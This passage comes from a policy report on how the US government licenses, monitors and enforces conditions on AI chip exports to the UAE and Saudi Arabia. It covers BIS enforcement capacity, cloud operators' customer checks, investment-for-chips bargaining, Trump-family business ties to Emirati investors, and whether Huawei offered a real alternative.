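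A smaller test will come sooner, when G42's place on the approved list expires. Data centres that already had Chinese-owned customers above the threshold must get a licence by mid-February, about seven weeks before that. If G42 applies for one, officials will learn which Chinese companies it serves just before they have to decide on its approval. If it doesn't apply, they will need another way to check that it has no Chinese-owned customers above the threshold.

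## What Washington could see and stop through the cloud companies

BIS has until 6 April 2027 to decide whether G42 stays on the approved-entity list. How much it knows by then about the customers of G42 and other companies depends on who runs the chips and who has to report. The table compares the Gulf arrangements with the data-centre programme of 2024 and the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, whose terms BIS published in full.

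| Arrangement | Who runs the chips | Who checks customers | Who reports customers to BIS | What can be cut off, and by whom | Terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre programme, 2024 | Approved operator | The operator | The operator, twice a year | Accounts, by the operator; future chips, by BIS | Yes |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Approved company | That company | Only companies with "national" approval | Accounts, by the company; future chips, by BIS | Yes |
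| Microsoft's UAE sites, 2024 and 2025 licences | Microsoft | Microsoft, and G42 when it resells | Unknown | Accounts, by Microsoft; future chips, by BIS | No |
| Stargate UAE | Oracle and OpenAI | Unknown how they share it | Unknown | Accounts and models, by Oracle and OpenAI | No |
| G42's own cloud, 2025 licence | G42 | G42 | G42 must report, contents unknown | Accounts, by G42; future chips and repairs, by BIS | No |
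| Humain's own cloud, 2025 licence | Humain | Humain | Humain must report, contents unknown | Accounts, by Humain; future chips and repairs, by BIS | No |
| Amazon's planned site in Riyadh | Amazon | Amazon, and Humain when it resells | Unknown | Accounts, by Amazon; future chips, by BIS | No |
| US companies on the July 2026 list | Each company | Each company | No known duty | Accounts, by the company; approval, by BIS | Yes |
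| G42 on the July 2026 list | G42 | G42 | No known duty | Accounts, by G42; approval, by BIS | Yes, except any separate promises |

Where an American company runs the chips, someone subject to US courts can close an account in minutes. Reporting is much less consistent. The Commerce Department has publicly confirmed reporting duties only for the chips it licensed to G42 and Humain, and G42's newer chips no longer need a licence.

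### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft's terms of service forbid this. Nine days later the company announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft said it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

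Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its technology. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms.

The investigators didn't open the customer's files in the second review either. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that they had used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. These included evidence of the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

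Microsoft therefore probably had some of the evidence in its records already, but didn't recognise it until journalists told it what to look for. Reporters also uncovered Shenzhen University's use of chips through Amazon's cloud. Two cases are too few to measure how well customer checks work, but they suggest that a large cloud company can hold the relevant records and still miss the problem. The invented Singapore tenant's bills, for example, would look the same as an honest AI company's.

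The cut-off was also incomplete. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. A tenant training a model could similarly save the half-trained model and resume on another company's chips. Closing the account would delay the tenant, but it would lose the work only if the next operator also turned it away.

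Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts and has given employees an anonymous way to report misuse. It is also re-examining how it manages staff who hold security clearances in certain foreign countries. This could matter in the Gulf, where an employee with a host government's clearance might not be free to tell headquarters what a state customer is doing. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, reports that Microsoft Israel's general manager and other senior staff left, and that the subsidiary now answers to Microsoft France instead of Dubai.

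Smith presented the cut-off as Microsoft's own decision under its terms of service, and no government is known to have asked for it. The case shows that Microsoft can shut off part of a foreign military's computing and is willing to do so even to a US ally, but it is poor evidence of how Microsoft would respond to an order from Washington.

### An order to Anthropic

A case from June 2026 is more informative about government orders. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic, an American AI company, from giving foreigners access to its two newest models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the order as applying to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic couldn't separate them from its American users, so it disabled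 both models for everyone late on Friday 12 June.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of its kind. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around the safeguards on one model's cybersecurity abilities. It complied, but said it had not received detailed written support for their position. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced in Willison (2026), and the company said it would begin restoring access the next day.

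The US government can therefore make an American company stop serving foreign customers very quickly, even if the company disagrees. The order would have applied in the Gulf too. Microsoft uses its UAE chips to offer Anthropic's models, so any customers there with access to these two models would have lost it without BIS having to ask a Gulf company for anything.

An order to close one tenant's account would be easier to follow than the one Anthropic received, because a cloud operator can suspend a single customer. But the legal basis would be different. According to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026), BIS based the Anthropic order on its power to control "emerging and foundational technologies" and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Those powers fit a new AI model better than an ordinary rental of chips. The November 2026 BIS rule on remote access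 gave the agency a clearer basis for acting against large rentals to Chinese-owned companies.

The department also has to know which account to close. It knew which Anthropic models it wanted to restrict, but it would have to pick out the Singapore tenant from a long customer list.

### BIS's staff and the chips it has licensed

BIS is a small agency that enforces export controls on everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. The table shows its resources in fiscal 2026 and what it has requested from Congress for fiscal 2027. The agency-wide figures come from Mondaq, and the enforcement figures come from Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

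| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July 2026 that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He was asking for money, but the workload figures support his claim. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) gives an average of 23 cases per field agent, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. More money may not solve the whole problem. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed, although its funding had roughly doubled since 2013.

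BIS doesn't say how many officers it has in the Gulf. In mid-2025 it had 12 overseas, in ten cities that included Dubai. If each city had at least one, Dubai had no more than three. The number overseas has since risen to 25, but BIS has not said where the new officers went. None were based in Saudi Arabia in mid-2025, so an officer probably had to fly in to inspect Humain's chips.

These officers carry out many of BIS's end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers before or after a shipment. BIS completed more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries in one year, an average of about 24 per country. The UAE may well get more because it is a major shipping hub.

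The known Gulf licences allow Microsoft the equivalent of about 25,800 H100s, and G42 and Humain about 88,000 each. That comes to roughly 200,000, not counting Oracle or anything that companies have bought under the July exemption.

G42's and Humain's 70,000 GB300s would fill about 970 cabinets, and Microsoft's GB300s about 100 more. Two officers could count this hardware in about a week, plus travel time, if the companies let them in.

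BIS can't check who owns every customer with a handful of officers, so it has to rely on the operators and choose a few customers to examine itself. Under the November rule, a Chinese-owned customer needs a licence only once it reaches about 760 H100s' worth of computing. The licensed chips could serve around 260 customers of that size at once, and new customers could replace them every few months. Someone would have to trace the ultimate owner of each one, often through shareholders in several countries.

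### A suspicious tenant at an American-run site

Suppose Microsoft runs the data centre with 10,000 H100s, and in the first week an engineer notices that the Singapore tenant's administrators all log in from Shenzhen.

A cloud company could easily miss who is using its chips or from where. If a tenant routed its connections through Singapore, an engineer would see nothing odd. If it bought its computing from G42, Microsoft might see only G42's account and have to ask G42 for the customer's details.

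Microsoft's compliance staff now have to find out who owns the tenant. They could suspend the account in the meantime, but suspending an honest customer would interrupt its work and might bring a claim for damages. In the Israeli case, Microsoft took 41 days from announcing its second review to announcing the cut-off. At that pace, a review that began at the end of the first week would cut the tenant off about 12 days before its two-month rental ended. If the engineer had noticed the logins a month in, the tenant would probably have finished before Microsoft cut it off.

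Suppose Microsoft finds the tenant's parent company in Shenzhen and closes the account. That ends the immediate risk at this site, but Microsoft still has to decide whether to tell BIS. A report might expose Microsoft's own failure to check the customer properly, and no known rule requires approved companies in the UAE to report such a case. If Microsoft doesn't report it, the tenant can try Oracle next.

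If it does report, the case goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has a poor record of following up. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers 642 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024. BIS had left 99 of them open. It had never carried out 23 of those, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put Chinese companies with bad results on a watch list. The BIS case system sends no reminders, and BIS managers learned of the problem from the auditors. The agency agreed to fix it.

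BIS might next send its officer from Dubai on an end-use check, to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as intended. The officer would find all 10,000 chips in their racks. Unless the officer also asked for the customer logs and could make sense of them, BIS might rate the check "favorable", which requires no follow-up.

Investigators would do better to demand the records from Microsoft in the United States, which they could do without the UAE's permission or a visit to Abu Dhabi. This is probably the greatest practical advantage of an American operator. The logs would show what the tenant rented and when, but proving who controlled the tenant might still require evidence from Singapore or China.

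A penalty would come years later, when the tenant's model was already obsolete. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia* (2026) says that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case.

The size of the fine would depend on what BIS counted as the unlawful transaction. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters 2026) gives the maximum for a violation as about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the tenant would have paid about $8.6 million for its 3,000 chips over 60 days, so the maximum would be about $17 million. But the November rule treats a prohibited change of use as a new transfer of the hardware. If BIS used the value of the chips instead, at an assumed $25,000 each, the maximum would be $150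 million.

David Peters, BIS's enforcement chief, told Congress that the fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". That seems right for the lower figure, which is trivial for Microsoft, but the higher figure would matter to the company, as would the threat of losing its exemption in the UAE.

### The same tenant at a site run by G42

If G42 ran the data centre, its engineers could spot the same logins and close the account just as quickly. G42 has a strong reason to be strict before April 2027, when it wants BIS to renew its approval. But if the tenant had friends in the Emirati government, a G42 compliance officer might hesitate to act.

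BIS might see the tenant's name without waiting for G42 if the two governments' shared monitoring system works as Helberg described it to Congress. Otherwise, G42 decides whether BIS hears about the case.

Getting G42's logs would also be harder. They are in Abu Dhabi, so investigators would need help from G42 or the Emirati authorities. If they sent an officer instead, they would usually notify the foreign government, the company or both before the visit, and Sheikh Tahnoon could learn of it from either. Advance notice could give a company time to end a questionable rental and alter its records, though it would be less useful to someone who had smuggled 400 chips to China, because they would be hard to bring back in time.

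If G42 let the officer count chips but refused to show the logs, BIS should rate the check "unverified". Its staff would then have to put G42 on an internal watch list and nominate it for the Unverified List, a public list of foreign companies that BIS could not check properly. The auditors found that BIS had not always completed these steps in Russia-related cases. Completing them would be far harder with G42, which is already on another list as a trusted buyer. The decision would probably go to the Commerce Secretary or the White House, where officials would also weigh Iran and Emirati investment.

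BIS would have few ways to stop the training run itself. It could ask G42 to close the account, and G42 would probably agree while its renewal was pending. If G42 refused, BIS could withdraw its approval and block new chips and repairs, but the training run would probably finish first. If the tenant's chips were at Stargate UAE instead, the US government could turn to Oracle.

BIS has also been reluctant to interfere with chips that are already running. Its May 2026 guidance, as Hogan Lovells summarised it, let data centres keep using "until further notice" chips that they might have received without a valid licence. This suggests that BIS would not readily order a large data centre to shut down.

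### Checking where the chips are

BIS could detect smuggling with fewer visits if chips proved their location through timing tests, which the Diffusion Rule suggested for companies like G42.

In a location test, a secure server near Abu Dhabi sends each chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the signed reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 400 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 60 milliseconds.

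A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. This largely answers the objection from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis that someone with access to a chip can falsify software that reports its location. But the test depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could use a cheap computer in Abu Dhabi to answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

The test would also catch a manager who trucks servers between sites ahead of an inspector. If all 10,000 chips have to respond on the same afternoon, each with its own key, and 400 are missing, only 9,600 responses will arrive. A broken chip won't respond either, so someone still has to check in person.

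None of the published Gulf terms requires such a test. G42's promised "cryptographic tracking" may include one, but the company hasn't said so. A test would be useful because officers would no longer have to count cabinets.

### Relying on a few large companies

The July 2026 list names only eight American technology companies. BIS can know the compliance staff at each, require the same records from all of them and compare the results. It could not do that with hundreds of small cloud firms. A large company can also afford specialists to investigate customers, and it has far more to lose in the United States than it can earn from one questionable customer.

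But these companies judge their own paying customers. Any operator serving a Gulf government or state-owned company would have a conflict of interest like Microsoft's over G42, because it could lose its business in the country if it offended that customer.

Another worry is that the government relies on these companies too much to punish them. BIS does penalise big American firms. It fined the software company Cadence $95 million, and in February 2026 it announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Peters said the settlement was the maximum the law allowed.

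Neither company is a close comparison. The US government runs much of its own work on Microsoft's and Amazon's systems, so a threat to cut either off from US-controlled technology is hardly credible. BIS could credibly threaten a fine, but even $252 million is less than 2 per cent of what Microsoft plans to spend in the UAE by 2029. BIS's best threat is probably to take a company off the approved list, which would halt its growth in the UAE without disrupting customers elsewhere. That threat would be more convincing if BIS had published the standards a company must meet to stay on the list.

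Concentration therefore helps the US government stop misuse more than detect it. The government can get an account closed by writing to one company, as the Anthropic case suggests. But if that company's checks are poor, a large share of the Gulf's chips is exposed to misuse at once, and BIS has few other ways to find out.

### No public breach so far

No breach of the Gulf chip conditions appears to have become public. None of the main cases Kessler described to Congress in July 2026 involved a Gulf licence. Those cases included Applied Materials, Cadence, the German manufacturer Bosch and three people accused of diverting servers through Southeast Asia.

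Not having heard of a serious breach is only slight evidence that the companies have complied. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a serious breach has occurred, and that a breach would have had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public by now. After hearing of none, that person should still put the chance of a breach at about 28 per cent.

One in ten is a guess, but the figure is probably low. The conditions are mostly secret, so an outsider who saw a Chinese engineer enter a data centre might not know that it was a violation. The operators have little reason to publicise their failures, and the two cloud cases described above became public through journalists. A contract dispute between Microsoft and G42 would go to arbitration, which is usually private.

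Cases also take years to close. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus that it opened during the period the auditors examined, too few for the auditors to judge how well it punished violators. If BIS had opened a case in May 2026, when G42's first licensed chips arrived, it would normally expect to close it in 2030 or 2031.

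## How chips, investment and political ties were traded

Gulf firms made their main public concessions while they were waiting for American chips. G42 scrapped its Huawei equipment, and Humain's chief executive said he would never buy any. In May 2025 the UAE's ambassador in Washington promised that Emirati buyers would accept regular audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). The Gulf firms' need for chips evidently affected what they bought and what they were willing to promise. The US government used that need to obtain investment, while Emirati officials and American companies pressed it to release the chips.

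### Before and after delivery

A buyer waiting for a licence has much to gain from it, and BIS loses little by withholding it. Chips keep working once they are installed, so later pressure depends on what the buyer still needs, such as newer chips, spare parts, software updates and repairs.

Suppose a Gulf company wants 10,000 chips this year and 10,000 next year, and each batch would earn it $100 million in profit. Losing American repairs and software would cost it $20 million for each batch installed. Once the first batch is running, a Chinese company offers it $30 million for secret access.

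| Stage | What the US government can still withhold | Cost to the buyer | Chance of being caught that makes the Chinese offer a bad bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first delivery | Both batches | $200 million | It has no chips to rent yet |
| After the first delivery | The second batch, and support for the first | $120 million | More than 25 per cent |
| After the second, if it wants no more | Support for both batches | $40 million | More than 75 per cent |

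Before the first delivery, the company should accept any security terms that cost it less than $200 million. That is the best time to demand outside auditors and access to customer records. After the second delivery, BIS would have to catch more than three-quarters of such rentals to deter the company, which is probably far more than its small staff could catch.

The numbers are invented, but a real buyer would probably want a third batch too, because AI chips become outdated quickly, as Soliman's memo for the Middle East Institute noted. The buyer also has to believe that the US government would refuse the next batch. If American officials would lose an investment deal, a chipmaker's goodwill or a military ally's help by refusing, the buyer may reasonably doubt that they would refuse.

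The July 2026 rule also changed who gains from delay. Chips can now go to any approved company unless BIS acts to stop them, whereas previously none could go to G42 until BIS acted. The American companies' approvals have no end date, but G42's expires automatically on 6 April 2027, when BIS can again apply pressure by waiting.

### A dollar of investment for a dollar of chips

In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The AI agreement that May linked part of this to chips. The UAE would "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Bloomberg, in the October story republished by The Star, reported that the UAE would match its chip shipments with investment, dollar for dollar.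 Neither government has published the agreement, so these could be two separate terms or two descriptions of the same one.

Either version would require much less than the UAE had already pledged. Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips* gives an estimated price of $25,000 for an H100. At that price, 500,000 chips a year would require $12.5 billion of investment annually, compared with an average of $140 billion a year under the pledge. Newer chips cost more, but even at double the price, the figure would be $25 billion. Matching the whole 5-gigawatt campus would require about $190 billion in total, if the campus cost as much per megawatt as Epoch AI estimates for the first phase of Stargate UAE. The terms therefore seem to have given the US government more say over where and when the UAE invested, rather than increasing the amount.

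Some of the investment might not be new. An Emirati fund could buy into a data centre that an American company was going to build anyway, and the two governments could count its stake as investment. Official figures differ too widely to show how much is new. The White House put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, while BIS's July 2026 rule, in the Federal Register, put it at more than $1 trillion. BIS may have included pledges or ordinary shareholdings.

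### Why the first chips took until the autumn

The reported reasons for the delay changed during 2025. In July, according to the financial news site investingLive, the Wall Street Journal reported that the sale might stay on hold unless the UAE accepted revised terms to address the security risks. Middle East Eye, citing the Journal, reported that the Commerce Department did not plan to approve any chips for G42.

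By early October the main obstacle was the UAE's investment in the US. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted it finalised first, according to a second Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. investingLive (2025) adds that the investments had not yet materialised and that officials still had national security concerns.

Bloomberg reported the first approvals a few days later. A US official told Bloomberg that the approvals came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount, but would not give the value of the chips or the investment. Other sources said the timing of further licences would depend partly on how those plans developed. Microsoft says it received its licences in September, before the Journal reported the hold-up, so Lutnick may not have applied the investment demand to every shipment.

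Lutnick evidently used the leverage. He held back something the UAE badly wanted, and the UAE turned part of a vague pledge into plans. It is harder to tell whether he could have used that leverage to get better security terms.

There are signs that security came second. The joint working group on the AI partnership held its first interagency meeting in March 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. By then BIS had licensed chips for Microsoft, Oracle and G42. In May 2025 Lutnick had said the agreement contained "strong security guarantees", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. He therefore had less reason to reopen those guarantees than the officials who found them too vague.

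The same thing happened when the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped most licensing in July 2026. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. It also credited the UAE with a commitment to preventing diversion, but announced no new terms on customers, audits or China.

Still, the first licences excluded G42, as the officials who were worried about China had wanted in July. When BIS approved G42's chips in November, the Commerce Department said the company would have to meet security and reporting requirements. Lutnick could have asked for both investment and security. If the UAE had planned to spend the money anyway, the investment was a small concession, and the UAE would still have had plenty of reason to accept stricter security terms.

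The matching terms may have weakened later US leverage more. If every dollar of chips brings a dollar of investment, an official who refuses a licence also turns away the investment, so a threat to refuse is less believable. The US government does gain one advantage, because Emirati-owned data centres in Texas would be within reach of American courts and sanctions, and it could threaten them even after the chips had arrived in Abu Dhabi. But doing so would be an extreme step against a close partner.

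### Chipmakers, investors and a wartime ally

Nvidia had the most obvious commercial reason to want the licences. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, who had championed the deal, were both reportedly frustrated by the delay. Huang also had access to President Trump. In July 2025 Trump lifted a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China after meeting Huang, Middle East Eye reported.

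A later case outside the Gulf raises more serious questions about Nvidia's influence. In November 2026, members of Congress asked the government to preserve its records on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites reports that the Commerce Department's smuggling inquiry passed to the Justice Department and then changed after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials. If these reports are right, Nvidia could influence enforcement as well as licensing.

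Less is publicly known about what the cloud companies asked for. Microsoft and Oracle had opposed the Diffusion Rule and had projects in the UAE, and they clearly benefited when the July 2026 rule exempted them from licensing. Their requests to officials before that rule do not appear to be public.

Emirati investors also own stakes in American AI companies. MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon's investment firm, has backed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. G42 invested in the chip designer Cerebras, and the US committee that reviews foreign investments cleared the deal on 31 March 2025, as Senate Banking Democrats note. Such stakes give American companies a reason to keep their investors happy, but they are not evidence that the companies lobbied for those investors. BIS's approved list for the UAE includes OpenAI but not Anthropic, so investment from MGX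 evidently does not guarantee a place on it.

Emirati officials lobbied the US government themselves. Sheikh Tahnoon visited the White House in March 2025. A month later, Adamson (2025) warned the administration in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* to be wary of Emirati efforts to court it for chips. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Jerusalem Post, the UAE approached the White House after the war with Iran began in 2026 and pointed to India, which had received better trade terms after becoming a major US defence partner in 2016.

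The comparison with India is only partly convincing. When India joined Country Group A:5 in 2018, it already belonged to three of the four international groups in which governments coordinate export controls on weapons-related goods. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Lutnick on 5 August 2026 that the UAE belongs to none of them and has not tried to join (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data centre secure. That distinction seems right, because an air base and a data centre need different kinds of protection.

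Career staff at the Commerce Department had warned against the July change, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which cites three former officials and two other people. The administration went ahead anyway. Officials are entitled to overrule their staff for diplomatic reasons, and wartime help from an ally is a substantial one. But the UAE's support in the war also gave it leverage, because it made it harder for the US government to deny the UAE chips.

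### World Liberty Financial, MGX and Binance

The Trump family also had business with Sheikh Tahnoon. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company tied to the sheikh agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, for a reported $500 million. Its co-founders include Trump's three sons and two sons of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy.

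A World Liberty spokesman confirmed and defended the investment after the Wall Street Journal revealed it in January 2026. According to press reports collected by Senate Banking Democrats, Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Warren later said the president had made $263 million from the deal, citing his financial disclosure. The higher figure may include later payments.

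After the investment, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board, according to Senate Banking Democrats. G42 needed US licences, and the president's family owned part of World Liberty.

In the second deal, made public in May 2025, MGX would invest $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and pay with USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. Its issuer keeps the dollar paid for each token in reserve and earns interest on it until somebody cashes the token in.

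The $2 billion was therefore an investment in Binance, not a payment to the Trump family. World Liberty gained because the circulation of its new token grew from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion, and because it could earn interest on the reserves. Bloomberg, as quoted by Senate Banking Democrats, calculated that a 4 per cent yield on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family. That income depends on Binance continuing to hold the tokens, as it did in July 2025.

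In July 2026, BIS promised to review MGX's licence applications favourably but gave no reason for singling out the firm. BIS can still attach conditions or refuse a licence, but its public promise makes a refusal less likely.

Warren called the rule corrupt. Senate Banking Democrats list ten government actions since January 2025 that they say benefited the UAE, including the end of the Diffusion Rule and G42's chip licence. Their strongest evidence is circumstantial. Sheikh Tahnoon was seeking chips from the US government around the time his side was buying into the president's family business, and the public did not learn of the stake for a year.

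World Liberty's spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that any claim of a link between the deal and the chip decisions was "100% false", and that Trump and Witkoff had played no part in the deal (*Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*, 2026). The White House also denied a connection and said the president's assets were in a trust managed by his children. A person close to Witkoff said Witkoff had been briefed on the G42 negotiations but was not involved in them.

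No public evidence so far shows that anyone traded chips for these investments. The chip decisions had other plausible motives, including the industry's opposition to the Diffusion Rule and Sacks's wish to get ahead of Huawei. The Biden administration had already licensed some chips for the UAE.

The conflict of interest exists whatever the motive, because refusing chips to G42 would have hurt a man whose companies were enriching the president's family. An Emirati official could reasonably expect this connection to count in G42's favour. That expectation weakens a US threat to cut off future chips, even if no American official ever thought about the payments.

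Warren and fellow Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin asked the State Department's watchdog in September 2025 to investigate Sacks and Witkoff, but it did not commit to doing so when it replied in December, according to Middle East Eye. In July 2026 Democratic Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he or Lutnick had discussed UAE export restrictions with World Liberty or the president's family. Kessler said he had not, but did not answer for Lutnick.

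Kamlager-Dove and Representative Gregory Meeks asked Lutnick this question in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026). They also asked what specific changes in the UAE's conduct, including toward China, had led the department to stop treating the country as a diversion risk. A detailed answer would be the best available evidence of what the US government got in return for its chips.

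### Could the Gulf have turned to Huawei?

Sacks and other supporters of the sales argued that buyers denied American chips would buy from China instead. The argument has some force because Huawei had approached both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and a country that builds its data centres around one company's chips also adopts that company's software, which makes switching expensive. An early refusal could therefore shut American companies out of a market for many years.

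But Huawei had little to sell. Its offer of a few thousand Ascend 910B chips to Emirati customers had drawn little interest by July 2025. By published estimates, the 910B is about as fast as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. An offer of 3,000 chips would have matched the computing power of about 375 Nvidia GB300s, or roughly five of the 1,400 server cabinets planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE.

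Huawei could not easily have offered many more chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Even a tenth of that output would have been 20,000 chips, while the UAE hoped to import 500,000 a year from the United States. BIS had also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. A Gulf company that bought them would have risked being penalized and hurting its chances of getting Nvidia chips.

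No figure for Huawei's chip exports to the Gulf in 2026 appears to be public. Chinese companies were still renting American chips abroad that year, widely enough for BIS to write a rule against it in November. Huawei probably still had few good chips to spare for export, since Chinese companies would have had less reason to rent American ones if it could meet demand at home.

Huawei also offered remote access to its better systems in China, which would not have required it to export anything. That might suit a Gulf company with ordinary commercial work, but not a government that wanted to keep sensitive data at home. Nor would it help the UAE become a centre for AI computing itself.

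The threat to turn to China was therefore weak in 2025, and the US government could have held out longer for detailed security terms without much risk of losing the Gulf to Huawei. The threat may grow stronger as Chinese production increases. Just Security notes that Gulf investors are already keeping other options open. MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris with the French AI company Mistral. But Nvidia is also a partner, so the project gives the UAE another source of AI models but not of chips.
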